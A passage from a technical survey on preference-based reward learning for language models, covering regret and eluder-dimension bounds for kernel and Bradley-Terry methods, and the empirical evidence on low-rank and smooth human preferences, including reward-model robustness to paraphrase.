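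With $T$ well-spread queries, feature $j$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, contributes about $\frac12\log(1+T\lambda_j/\rho)$ to the information gain. For a linear reward, each of the $d$ features contributes order $\log T$. For a Matérn kernel, $\lambda_j\approx j^{-(2\nu+d)/d}$, so about $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ features have $T\lambda_j$ above 1, and the remaining features together contribute at most the same order. These rates also hold for comparisons, because the eigenvalues of the dueling kernel are twice those of the original kernel.

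Dey and colleagues connect the two measures. Let $\mathcal R$ be the RKHS ball of radius $W$ and set $\rho=(\epsilon/2W)^2$. Their lemma states that if

$$\Gamma_\rho(n)\le \tfrac n2\log\tfrac32$$

for some $n$, then $\dim_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon)<n$. The constant has a simple origin. If a query is independent of the earlier ones, some difference between two rewards is small on those queries and large on the new one. Since the difference has norm at most $2W$, the kernel's variance at the new query must be more than half of $\rho$. The query then adds more than $\frac12\log\frac32$, about 0.2, to the log-determinant. A sequence of $n$ independent queries would push the information gain above the limit in the lemma.

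For a Matérn kernel, the lemma gives an eluder dimension of at most about $\epsilon^{-d/\nu}$. This bound has the right order because a bump of height $\epsilon$ and width $\epsilon^{1/\nu}$ has bounded norm, and about $\epsilon^{-d/\nu}$ such bumps fit side by side. The reward could be zero everywhere except on any one of these bumps, as in the example with 1,000 responses.

### Low rank does not shorten the search

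The same example gives a lower bound on the eluder dimension of a low-rank class. Suppose the rewards are bilinear, $a_u^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$, with $p$ user features and $q$ response features, and each query can test a single entry of $\Theta$. A matrix with one non-zero entry has rank 1, so even if every entry tested so far is zero, any untested entry could be the only non-zero one. The eluder dimension is therefore at least $pq$. It is at most of order $pq\log(1/\epsilon)$, because the class is a subset of the linear rewards with $pq$ weights.

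With 50 user features and 768 response features, the eluder dimension is at least 38,400 at any rank, although a matrix of rank 5 has only 4,065 free parameters. The information gain depends only on the kernel, so it doesn't change with rank either. Low rank still lowers the covering number, which cuts the general regret bound to about a third in this example. Regret may be much lower than the bound, especially if incoherence rules out matrices with a single large entry.

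### The loss from adapting every round

Dey and colleagues compare three regret bounds for Matérn kernels with numerical rewards. The last column sets $\nu=d$.

| Method | Regret bound, up to logarithms | $\nu=d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension and covering number at $\epsilon=T^{-2}$ | $T^{1/2+2d/\nu}$ | $T^{5/2}$ |
| Kernel confidence bounds, updated every round | $T^{1/2+d/(2\nu+d)}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |
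| Kernel confidence bounds, updated in phases | $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

Regret never exceeds order $T$, so the first bound is vacuous when $\nu=d$. Much of the loss comes from requiring a precision of $T^{-2}$. The same argument gives a bound of about $T^{4/5}$ if it uses coarser precisions for both the covering number and the eluder dimension, balanced against the regret from ignoring smaller errors.

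In the second method, the learner updates after every answer, so its queries depend on earlier noise and its confidence bounds must be wider by a factor of about $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)}$. In the third method, the learner fixes a rule for choosing each phase's queries without looking at that phase's answers, so the narrower bounds for independent noise apply. These narrower bounds require a finite set of responses, or a fine grid and the assumption that the objective varies smoothly between grid points.

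### Comparisons in a few long rounds

Kayal and colleagues apply this idea to Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their algorithm starts with all responses as candidates and divides the $T$ comparisons into rounds. The first round has about $\sqrt T$ comparisons, and each later one has about $\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number in the previous round. With $T=10{,}000$, the rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625 comparisons, and a final round has the remaining 112.

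Within a round, the algorithm always asks about the pair of candidate responses whose reward gap is most uncertain. This uncertainty depends on which pairs people have compared, not on what they answered. At the end of the round, the algorithm fits a reward function to that round's answers by kernel logistic regression. It then drops every response whose chance of beating some other candidate has an upper confidence bound below one half, since such a response is unlikely to be best.

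With high probability, the regret for a finite set $\mathcal Y$ of responses is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\,\Gamma(T)\,\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)},$$

up to further logarithmic factors. Kayal and colleagues compare this with two earlier algorithms for the same problem, whose bounds are of order $\kappa^2\,\Gamma(T)\sqrt T$ and $(T\,\Gamma(T))^{3/4}$. With $\nu=d$, the information gain is about $T^{1/3}$. The earlier bounds are then $T^{5/6}$ and $T$, and the new one is $T^{2/3}$.

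The factor $\kappa$ is the exponential factor $1/\gamma$ from the linear model, and it exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5. Because the algorithm removes clearly inferior responses, the analysis can replace $\kappa$ with 6 after the first round, which corresponds to pairs where the better response wins at most 79 percent of the time. The first round still depends on $\kappa$, and the theorem holds only once $T$ exceeds a threshold, which presumably grows with $\kappa$.

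The number of responses enters only through a logarithm, and $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal Y|}$ is about 33 for the $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Computation is a greater obstacle for text, because the algorithm has to search all remaining pairs for the most uncertain one.

In simulations with 60 runs per setting, the algorithm had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB, the earlier method with the $\kappa^2$ bound. The test functions included smooth functions of one variable and the Ackley function, which has many local maxima when used as a reward. Another test used star ratings as rewards for 275 restaurants on Yelp, with 32-dimensional embeddings of their reviews. Regret stayed roughly level within each round and dropped sharply between rounds, so users would see many poor options early on.

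### Why one bit can be enough

To reach an error of $\epsilon$ with a Matérn kernel, the algorithm needs about

$$\epsilon^{-(2+d/\nu)}$$

comparisons, the same order as the known lower bound for noisy numerical scores. The bumps explain this number. The best response may lie on a bump of height $\epsilon$, there are about $\epsilon^{-d/\nu}$ places where it could be, and checking each place takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ noisy observations. Over $T$ rounds, this gives regret of order $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$, the exponent in the last row of the table.

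Numerical scores have the same rate because they are noisy too. Suppose a person forms a noisy score for each response and picks the higher one. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When the two responses are equally good, the choice contains three quarters as much Fisher information about the reward gap as the difference between the noisy scores. When the gap is 5, it contains only about 2 percent as much. Choices are therefore nearly as informative as score differences for close pairs, which the algorithm asks about in its later rounds.

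Kayal and colleagues present the match between comparisons and numerical feedback as informal. Two noisy scores can simulate one comparison, so learning from comparisons can save at most a factor of two. But the lower bound for scores assumes Gaussian noise rather than Gumbel noise. The match also depends on the noise having a fixed size. If people could give precise scores, comparisons would be clearly worse.

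### One comparison for a whole episode

Many tasks take several steps, and a person may judge only the whole sequence. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) study this setting in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, with episodes of $H$ steps. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and finds out only which sequence the person prefers. The reward and the transition probabilities belong to a Matérn RKHS on a $d$-dimensional space of states and actions.

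Their algorithm, PROSTO, does the following in each episode:

- It fits the reward by kernel logistic regression to all earlier comparisons, using the summed features of each sequence.
- It draws two random functions, which vary most in directions that the data have rarely tested, and adds each to a separate copy of the estimated reward.
- For each copy, it works backwards from the last step to estimate the long-term value of every action, with a bonus for uncertain transitions.
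- It runs the two policies that maximize these values and asks for a comparison.

The random functions replace the usual bonus for uncertain rewards. That bonus would depend on the whole sequence of states, which is unknown before the learner acts.

The backward step is why the estimates must have small norms. At each step, the learner fits a regression to values that it estimated from the same data. Its confidence bounds must therefore hold for every value function that it might have computed. If the estimated rewards have norm up to $R$, the log covering number of this set includes a term of order

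$$(R/\epsilon)^{d/\nu}.$$

In a linear model, the log covering number depends on $R$ only logarithmically. Here, if $\nu=d/4$ and $R$ grew like $\sqrt K$, it would grow like $K^2$, and the confidence bounds would be useless. PROSTO prevents this with penalties that grow like $K^{d/(\nu+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the square of the penalty that gives the minimax rate in ordinary kernel logistic regression, so the estimates have more bias but smaller norms. The random functions are too rough to belong to the RKHS, but with high probability each lies within $\epsilon$ of a function in a somewhat larger RKHS ball.

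The resulting regret is at most of order

$$K^{1-\frac{\nu^2}{(\nu+d)(2\nu+d)}},$$

multiplied by powers of $H$ and by $\kappa$. For $\nu=d$ this is $K^{5/6}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in the one-step case. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the gap between two sequences can reach $H$. With ten steps, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, and PROSTO has no stage that removes this factor.

The bound is sublinear for every Matérn kernel, but it can be almost linear in high dimensions. With $d=768$ and $\nu=2.5$, the exponent is about 0.99999. Even in the one-step case, halving the bound on average regret would take about $10^{93}$ times as many comparisons.

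Hu and Simchi-Levi determine the minimax regret for a similar model in which the learner observes a numerical reward at every step. With $d_S$ state dimensions and $d_A$ action dimensions, the exponent is the larger of

$$\frac{\nu+d_A}{2\nu+d_A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\nu+d_A+\frac32 d_S}{2\nu+d_A+2d_S}.$$

The first is the exponent of a one-step problem over the actions alone, and the second comes from learning values across states. Both are below $(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)$, the exponent for a learner that can choose every coordinate. After the first step, the environment determines the state, and the model's assumptions limit how often any small region of states can occur. A bump hidden in such a region therefore affects few episodes.

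The table sets $\nu=d$ and splits the dimensions equally between states and actions.

| Setting | Feedback | Exponent | Extra data to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (Kayal and colleagues) | One comparison per round | 2/3 | 8 times |
| Several steps (Hu and Simchi-Levi) | A numerical reward at every step | 9/14 | 7 times |
| Several steps (Pavlovic and colleagues) | One comparison per episode | 5/6 | 64 times |

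The difference between 5/6 and 9/14 may overstate how much worse comparisons are than numerical rewards, because Pavlovic and colleagues have only an upper bound and leave open whether a better algorithm exists. The methods with the best guarantees for numerical rewards divide the space into regions and learn each one separately. They do not carry over to comparisons, because one comparison covers a sequence that may cross many regions.

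For general reward classes, Mao, Fan and colleagues prove in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* a regret bound for learning from comparisons of whole sequences. The bound is of order $\sqrt T$ times a new version of the eluder dimension. In linear models, this dimension is of order $dH$, and the bound is near-optimal except for factors that depend on the horizon and on the flatness of the logistic curve.

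*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical method. The planner favours sequences with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, and the method asks about pairs with the same two properties. The regret bound depends on the information gain and assumes well-calibrated Gaussian process models, but the implementation uses ensembles of neural networks. On simulated robot tasks with simulated choices, the method needed less data on average than earlier preference-based methods.

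### Greedy sampling with a penalty

RLHF's usual KL penalty for departing from the reference policy can make deliberate exploration unnecessary. KL-regularized regret measures the shortfall in the penalized objective, so the benchmark is the optimal randomized policy rather than the single best response. Greedy sampling updates the reward estimate after each round and uses the policy that is optimal for it, with no bonus for uncertainty.

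Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling, which draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, has regret of order $\log T$. This holds because every candidate policy keeps each response's probability within a factor $e^{\eta}$ of its reference probability. The bound still includes the eluder dimension and a factor of $e^\eta$.

Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension. For numerical rewards, and a finite class of them, they bound the regret by order

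$$\eta\, e^{2\eta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{|\mathcal R|\,T}{\delta},$$

and they extend the approach to Bradley-Terry comparisons. The penalized objective is flat at its maximum, so the loss in round $t$ is at most $\eta$ times a squared error in the estimated reward. The policy that appears in this error is never far from the policies that generated the data, so the error is at most of order $e^{2\eta}/t$, up to logarithms and the size of the class. Adding $1/t$ over all rounds gives $\log T$. The size of the class is enough again because the data always resemble the responses that the policy will produce.

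In the example with 1,000 responses, the search problem disappears because, with a uniform reference policy and $\eta=1$, the optimal policy picks the good response only 0.27 percent of the time. A learner that always follows the reference policy loses just 0.0007 per round. For the optimal policy to pick the good response half the time, $\eta$ would have to be 6.9, which would make $e^{2\eta}$ about a million.

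Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and optimistic exploration does when it is weak. If the optimistic bound has the eluder dimension in place of $e^{2\eta}$, the two bounds are equal at $\eta\approx3.5$ in this example. Wang and colleagues also cite a polylogarithmic bound for greedy sampling when preferences are bilinear in the features of the two responses, but it requires the data to cover all feature directions.

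The logarithmic rate does not extend to Sobolev classes, whose metric entropy grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. If the squared error falls at the minimax rate $t^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, the same steps give regret of order $T^{d/(2s+d)}$. For $\nu=d$ this is $T^{1/4}$, far below $T^{2/3}$, but this regret is measured against a less demanding benchmark.

### Bounded regret and the missing gap

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains an even stronger result for a single reward function, with total expected regret staying bounded however long the system runs. As in Kang's later result for many users, regret counts only the loss from the response that the fitted reward ranks first.

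The two conditions are also the same: a compact class of continuous rewards, and a gap of at least $\Delta_{\min}$ between the best response and all others. A Sobolev ball with $s>d/2$ meets the first condition because its functions are continuous and, for any $\epsilon$, a finite number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ cover it.

The second condition fails if the responses form a connected set, such as all lengths between 100 and 500 words. Near the best response, a continuous reward takes values arbitrarily close to the maximum, so there is no gap. With the reward $-(\ell-3)^2$ from the linear case, where $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words, the reward for a 301-word response is only 0.0001 below the maximum, which is reached at 300 words.

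Kang intends the condition for language models, whose responses are discrete sequences of tokens. Discrete responses don't guarantee it, because a Sobolev ball also contains the zero function, under which all responses tie. The ball would have to exclude every reward with a small gap between the best response and the others, and smoothness limits which rewards remain. For a reward of order 1 with norm at most 1 on the unit interval, the rewards of responses at $z$ and $z'$ differ by at most $\sqrt{|z-z'|}$. A gap of 0.5 then requires every alternative to be at least 0.25 away from the best response. Across all rewards in the class, at most five responses could be best, and none of them could have a paraphrase with nearly the same embedding.

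Without the gap, the bump argument also applies to Kang's regret. A bump of height about $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$ can go undetected for $T$ rounds, whichever pairs the learner compares. Worst-case regret over a full Sobolev ball must therefore grow at least like $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ for $\nu=d$.

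## Evidence that human preferences are low-rank or smooth

Data can support low rank only relative to the number of users, and smoothness only relative to a particular embedding. A table of 20 users has rank at most 20, so its rank is evidence for the assumption only when it is far below 20. Any reward is smooth in some embedding, because the embedding could include the reward itself as a coordinate.

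For low rank, there are three separate claims to test:

- A few dimensions account for most of the variation in people's preferences.
- A low-rank model predicts choices outside its training data.
- A low-rank model helps with new users.

One of these can hold without the others. For example, if everyone had the same reward, one dimension would account for all the variation, but a model with separate weights for each user would predict preferences no better than one with a single shared reward.

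### Do a few dimensions account for the variation?

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories of reasons capture more than 89 percent of preference variation across individuals. They used 18,319 choices from single-turn English conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. GPT-4o was given each pair of answers with the visitor's choice and listed likely reasons for the choice, producing 4,469 distinct reasons. GPT-4o then grouped these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that occurred in at least 1 percent of the data. Clarity appeared in 48 percent of the choices, thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent.

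The 89 percent is the share of distinct reasons that fall into the 21 categories. It is not a share of variance, and it gives no information about rank, because the analysis never connects two choices by the same person. The figure could be just as high if all visitors shared one reward that valued all 21 qualities. Humor counts as one category, but it could require as many dimensions as there are people if everyone finds different things funny. Vodrahalli and colleagues leave modelling individual users to future work.

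To check the reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 20 pairs to each of 50 people and asked why someone else had preferred the winning response. The raters could pick several of six options. They picked GPT-4o's explanation for that pair more than 70 percent of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35 percent of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the categories cover over 90 percent of real human preferences. But the raters could only judge whether an explanation was plausible, since they didn't know why the other person had made the choice.

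The categories correspond to real differences between responses. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but GPT-3.5 ranked first for conciseness and GPT-4 third. Fine-tuning on the choices labelled with conciseness made responses 60 percent shorter. The study therefore supports the view that a short list of qualities matters in this dataset, which contains many technical questions and many answers from weak models.

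*SpeechCritic* (2026) tests something closer to a linear reward model. Raters compared speech clips overall and on five dimensions. A logistic model predicted the majority's overall choice from the equally weighted sum of the five preferences. A more flexible model with separate terms for each dimension was 92.1 percent accurate, which was no better. A few features can therefore predict the majority choice, usually among three raters. But taking a majority removes the individual differences that a low-rank model describes. Raters may also score a clip higher on every dimension because they like it overall.

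Researchers sometimes choose the number of dimensions themselves. *From Weights to Words* (2026) used a language model to propose separate pools of dimensions for moral dilemmas and films, then kept the ten in each pool along which the corpus varied most. This criterion doesn't measure disagreement between people, who may not care about a dimension along which films vary widely.

A direct test of low rank would collect many people's ratings of the same responses and compute how quickly the singular values of the resulting rating matrix fall. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides dense ratings of alternative responses to open-ended questions. On some pairs, the raters split almost evenly across all the options. This could come from stable differences in taste or from indifference, and telling them apart requires several ratings from each person.

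### Predicting the choices of simulated users

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fit shared features and user weights to language-model responses in *LoRe*. Their features are linear in a 4,096-dimensional embedding from an existing reward model. They choose the number of features, from 2 to 50, by cross-validation. Each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, so two users with opposite tastes need two features even though their rewards form a table of rank 1.

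The LoRe paper first simulated users with PersonalLLM, making each user's reward a weighted average of the benchmark's ten reward-model scores. With very diverse users, LoRe predicted 93.3 percent of new users' choices from nine comparisons each, compared with 86.4 percent for a single linear reward. With nearly uniform users, the figures were 96.1 and 93.1 percent.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as a weighted average of $K$ prototypes. One version of the model, PAL-B, has rank at most $K$. The other, PAL-A, gives each user an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it, as in the earlier example of ideal lengths. Its rank can therefore exceed $K$, but is at most one more than the dimension of the space in which it measures distance.

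One test of PAL-B used a version of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, in which the preference labels come from a simulated majority that prefers longer summaries and a minority that prefers shorter ones. With two prototypes and ten comparisons per new user, the larger PAL-B model predicted 91.6 percent of new users' choices, compared with 55.4 percent for a model without personalization.

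As in the LoCo-RLHF experiments, the low rank comes from how the researchers simulated the users, so these results are not evidence about real people.

### Predicting the choices of real users

Bose and colleagues also used the original TL;DR labels from 40 paid workers. They learned the features from 20 workers and tested LoRe on the other 20, with 50 comparisons from each. When each of the first 20 workers supplied 150 comparisons, LoRe predicted 66.7 percent of the new workers' choices, while a single reward predicted 64.3 percent. The difference is roughly twice the standard deviation across random splits. Without repeated judgments of the same pairs, it's hard to tell how close 66.7 percent is to the best possible accuracy.

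With only 100 comparisons from each of the first 20 workers, LoRe's accuracy was almost the same, at 66.2 percent, but the single reward's accuracy fell to 60.0 percent. If the single reward failed only because workers disagreed, more data would not have helped it. Its improvement with more data suggests that much of LoRe's apparent advantage came from estimation error in the baseline, which fit 4,096 weights to only 2,000 comparisons. LoRe has even more weights, so the number of weights alone doesn't explain the difference.

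The larger test of LoRe used PRISM, a collection of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. LoRe learned features from 643 people and was tested on another 643, with fewer than four comparisons per person on average. It predicted 71.0 percent of the new users' choices, compared with 61.0 percent for the single reward. Accuracy rose steadily as each new user provided more comparisons, which suggests that the user weights contributed to the gain.

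Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, obtained the opposite result on PRISM. They trained all methods on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using about 27,000 comparisons from 1,232 people, roughly 11 times as many as Bose and colleagues used. A single reward predicted 77.9 percent of the choices of 139 new users. The personalized methods ranged from 52.8 to 74.3 percent, with LoRe at 66.0 and PAL at 70.7 percent.

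| Study | Dataset | New users | Single reward | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, very diverse | 1,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TL;DR, preferences set by length | Simulated groups | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Bose and colleagues | TL;DR, original labels | 20 real | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 643 real | 61.0% | 71.0% |
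| Rezk and colleagues | PRISM | 139 real | 77.9% | 66.0% (LoRe) |

The two PRISM results are not directly comparable because the embeddings, users, and amounts of data differ. Still, 77.9 percent is higher than any figure Bose and colleagues report for PRISM, so their single-reward baseline was probably weak. Rezk and colleagues attribute such conflicts to missing baselines, inconsistent dataset choices, and released code that does not reproduce published results.

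This shows that personalization can do more harm than good when each new user supplies only about 15 comparisons, but it does not refute low rank as a description of preferences. A low-rank class includes a single reward as the case where all users have the same weights. If both models use the same network, a 12-point loss must therefore come from estimation or training, not from approximation error.

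Two other tests on real people give weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues trained PAL-B on human choices between images in Pick-a-Pic. On 7,804 test pairs, it was 2 to 2.5 percent more accurate than PickScore, an existing reward model with over 150 times as many trained parameters. PAL-B and PickScore differ in more than user weights, so the gain may not come from personalization.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 real TL;DR workers into two clusters. One shared model predicted 52.1 percent of choices correctly, and the separate models reached 53.2 and 52.7 percent, all close to chance. The clusters are based on a learned vector for each worker. With eight-coordinate vectors, the most similar pair they highlight has a cosine similarity of 0.80, but 21 random vectors with eight coordinates would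 be expected to contain about one such pair. They highlight different pairs of workers when the vectors have 16 coordinates, so the clusters may not reflect stable groups.

Low rank is therefore a useful approximation on some datasets of real choices, but its advantage over a single well-trained reward model is uncertain. A low fitted rank may also result from how the dataset was collected. Chen and colleagues note that existing datasets were collected under strict rubrics, which probably make raters' choices more alike. To show that low rank is a property of people, a study would have to find the same few dimensions in the same people across different tasks, without a rubric.

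### Better rankings, but not better responses

A reward model that predicts a user's choices may still not help a system write what that user wants. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the user's estimated reward to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This avoids training a separate language model for each user.

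Rezk and colleagues defined policy accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the combined score ranks the preferred response higher. Its correlation with reward accuracy, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.08 and 0.31. At 0.31, the two measures rank about 65 percent of pairs of methods in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation on TL;DR is imprecise because only eight methods had both measures. LoRe was an exception on that dataset, with 83 percent reward accuracy and 81 percent policy accuracy, but they describe the preferences in their version of TL;DR as binary and stylistic.

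They then built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark in which a system writes the title of a researcher's paper from its abstract. The researcher's own title counts as the preferred response, and the title of a similar paper as the rejected one. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles that matched the real ones almost equally well. Kendall's tau between reward accuracy and word overlap with the real title was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15.

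The usual way to evaluate guided responses did not reveal this problem. The single reward model scored the responses it had guided above unguided ones 99.9 percent of the time. For models with at least three billion parameters, putting examples of the user's choices in the prompt worked better than any reward-guided method. At seven billion parameters, it beat the best of those methods by about 3 points of word overlap.

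Pref-LaMP is a limited test of personal taste because the rejected title belongs to another paper. A model can often pick the right title from the topic without knowing anything about the author, which may be why the single reward reached 85 percent. Guided decoding also has to score unfinished responses, but most of the reward models learned from complete ones. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this but found the same gaps with GenARM, which is designed for token-by-token guidance. Their results are therefore evidence about whether personalized rewards are useful, not about the rank of preferences.

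A later benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), found that personal choices are still difficult to predict. No reward model it tested exceeded 76 percent accuracy in any domain. The benchmark's oracle was almost perfect, so noisy labels are probably not the main cause of the errors. Larger models weren't always better. The 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2's reward model beat the 20-billion version in all three domains.

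### What happens when a response is rephrased

The theoretical work on Sobolev and Hölder rewards assumes smoothness and does not test it on human ratings. A partial test is to rephrase a response without changing its meaning and see whether a reward model's output changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) did this with the comparisons in *RewardBench* (2024), which cover chat, reasoning and safety. It applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks.

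Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all ten lost accuracy. The most accurate of the seven that output a numerical score was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes. The researchers also trained their own reward model, with and without a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently.

| Type of comparison | Original accuracy, no penalty | Drop from paraphrasing, no penalty | Drop from other changes, no penalty | Drop from paraphrasing, with penalty |
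|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points | 5.5 points |

Paraphrasing therefore did less damage than most other changes, except on safety. Some of the damage may be legitimate, because an automatic paraphrase can change the meaning. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers read 40 paraphrases by GPT-4.1 and found that 39 preserved the meaning. The exception was a response to a prompt with one correct answer, such as the name of a country.

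The penalty is closely related to a Sobolev norm. If $v$ is the rating in the data and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$, the training loss is the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-v\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2 .$$

When the paraphrase moves the embedding by a small vector $\delta$, the last term is about $\alpha(\delta^\top\nabla r)^2$. This term penalizes the reward's slope only in the direction of the paraphrase, while a Sobolev norm penalizes slopes in all directions. The reward can still change sharply in other directions, such as between a correct and an incorrect answer.

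The penalty lowered accuracy on the original comparisons by 2 to 6 points, but it made the model more robust to changes that were absent from its training. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to choose responses or to train on them, a language-model judge preferred the results from the penalized model in up to 59 percent of cases. Smoothness across wordings therefore seems to be a useful approximation for training reward models.

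Rephrasing the prompt can also change the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) gives vision-language reward models several paraphrases of a robot's goal and asks them to score the same recorded attempt. It measures how often at least one paraphrase gets a failing score and another a successful one. Adding paraphrases can raise this share but never lower it, so a fair comparison between models requires the same number of paraphrases for each.

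None of these tests measures the smoothness of human preferences. Wu and colleagues kept the original labels and did not ask people to judge the rephrased responses. A changed score does not prove that even the reward models are rough, because two paraphrases may be far apart in the embedding, and a Sobolev class limits changes in reward only relative to that distance.

A reward model's errors on similar responses are also hard to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* found that model scores correlate less with human ratings among responses of similar quality. The models may fail to capture subtle preferences, but correlations also tend to fall when responses cover a narrower range of quality.

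### Sharp boundaries and the choice of embedding

A reward for correctness can change abruptly when the text barely changes. In one *RewardBench* problem, for example, the correct answer is 76 degrees and the rejected response gives 90. The benchmark's correct and wrong mathematics answers also differ in format, with every correct answer in a box and every wrong one after a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one reward model fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent. This was still well above chance, so the model could partly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but it had also relied on the format.

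Learning such a boundary takes more comparisons when the embedding places the two answers closer together. Suppose responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct answer has a reward 3 higher than the wrong one. If the answers are 0.01 apart, the order-1 bound $|r(z)-r(z')|\le W\sqrt{|z-z'|}$ requires $W$ to be at least 30. If they are at opposite ends of the line, $W$ can be as small as 3. In one dimension and at order 1, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $W$, so the first embedding requires about ten times as many as the second. But producing an embedding that separates correct from incorrect answers requires a way to check which answers are correct.

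Safety raises the same problem, since one dangerous instruction can make an otherwise helpful response unacceptable. The 11.8-point drop from paraphrasing may reflect such a boundary. Wu and colleagues note that the training data did not explicitly include safety examples, which may also explain the drop.

To test smoothness directly, researchers could ask people to rate original responses, paraphrases, and versions with one small but important change. They could then compare the differences in ratings with the distances in a given embedding. If edits that moved a response only slightly in the embedding often changed its rating a lot, the reward would be rough in that embedding, even if paraphrases had almost no effect.

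## Choosing a class, and what happens when the true reward lies outside it

Few developers have the data to test low rank or smoothness directly, so they usually choose a class on weaker grounds, such as how many comparisons they can afford. To put the classes on one problem, take 1,000 users, 768 response features and a target squared error of 0.01 in the reward gap, and set all constants to 1. A class with a fixed number of parameters then needs 100 comparisons per parameter. A smooth reward of order $s$ on data of intrinsic dimension $d_0$ needs

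$$n = 0.01^{-(2s+d_0)/(2s)} = 10^{\,2+d_0/s},$$

so only the ratio of $s$ to $d_0$ matters.

| Reward class | Free parameters | Comparisons | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear reward for everyone | 768 | 76,800 | 77 |
| Rank-5 linear rewards | 8,815 | about 880,000 | about 880 |
| A separate linear reward for each user | 768,000 | 76.8 million | 76,800 |
| One smooth reward, $s=d_0$ | – | 1,000 | 1 |
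| One smooth reward, $s=d_0/2$ | – | 10,000 | 10 |
| One smooth reward, $s=d_0/5$ | – | 10 million | 10,000 |

These counts are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Under the large-sample formula for logistic regression, the counts for linear and low-rank rewards are at least four times as large. Large reward gaps raise all the counts much further, and the constants for Sobolev classes can depend heavily on dimension.

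A smooth reward needs fewer comparisons than a linear one when $d_0$ is less than about 2.9 times $s$. For a reward with two derivatives, the data can have at most five dimensions. Which class needs fewer comparisons also depends on the target error, because halving the typical error takes 4 times as many comparisons for a linear or low-rank reward, but 16 times as many for a smooth reward with $s=d_0/2$ and 128 times as many with $s=d_0/5$.

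### Smooth features shared by many users

Low rank and smoothness restrict different things, so a class can assume both. Let each user's reward be a weighted sum of $k$ shared features, as in any low-rank class, but let each feature be an unknown smooth function of the embedding. Suppose the absolute values of a user's weights sum to at most 1. Moving every feature by $\epsilon$ then moves the reward by at most $\epsilon$, so one can cover the features and the weights separately. Up to constants,

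$$\log N(\epsilon,\mathcal R) \approx k\,\epsilon^{-d_0/s} + Uk\log\frac1\epsilon .$$

The first term is $k$ times the entropy of one smooth function, and the second counts the $Uk$ user weights. With constants set to 1, the number of comparisons for a squared error of 0.01 is about

$$k\cdot 10^{\,2+d_0/s} + 100\,Uk .$$

For 1,000 users and $k=5$, learning the weights takes 500,000 comparisons. If $s=d_0/2$, learning the features takes another 50,000, for a total of 550,000. Learning a separate smooth reward for each user would take 10 million. If $s=d_0/5$, the features alone take 50 million comparisons, but separate rewards would take 10 billion. With shared features, each additional user requires about 500 comparisons, however rough the features are.

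Park and colleagues' guarantee for shared features covers such a class in principle. But it uses the covering number at radius $1/n$, where the entropy of the features is $k\,n^{d_0/s}$. Dividing this entropy by $n$ gives a bound that shrinks as $n$ grows only if $s > d_0$. A localized argument like the one for a single smooth reward would probably remove this restriction, but the guarantee would still need diverse users.

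### The cost of a wrong choice

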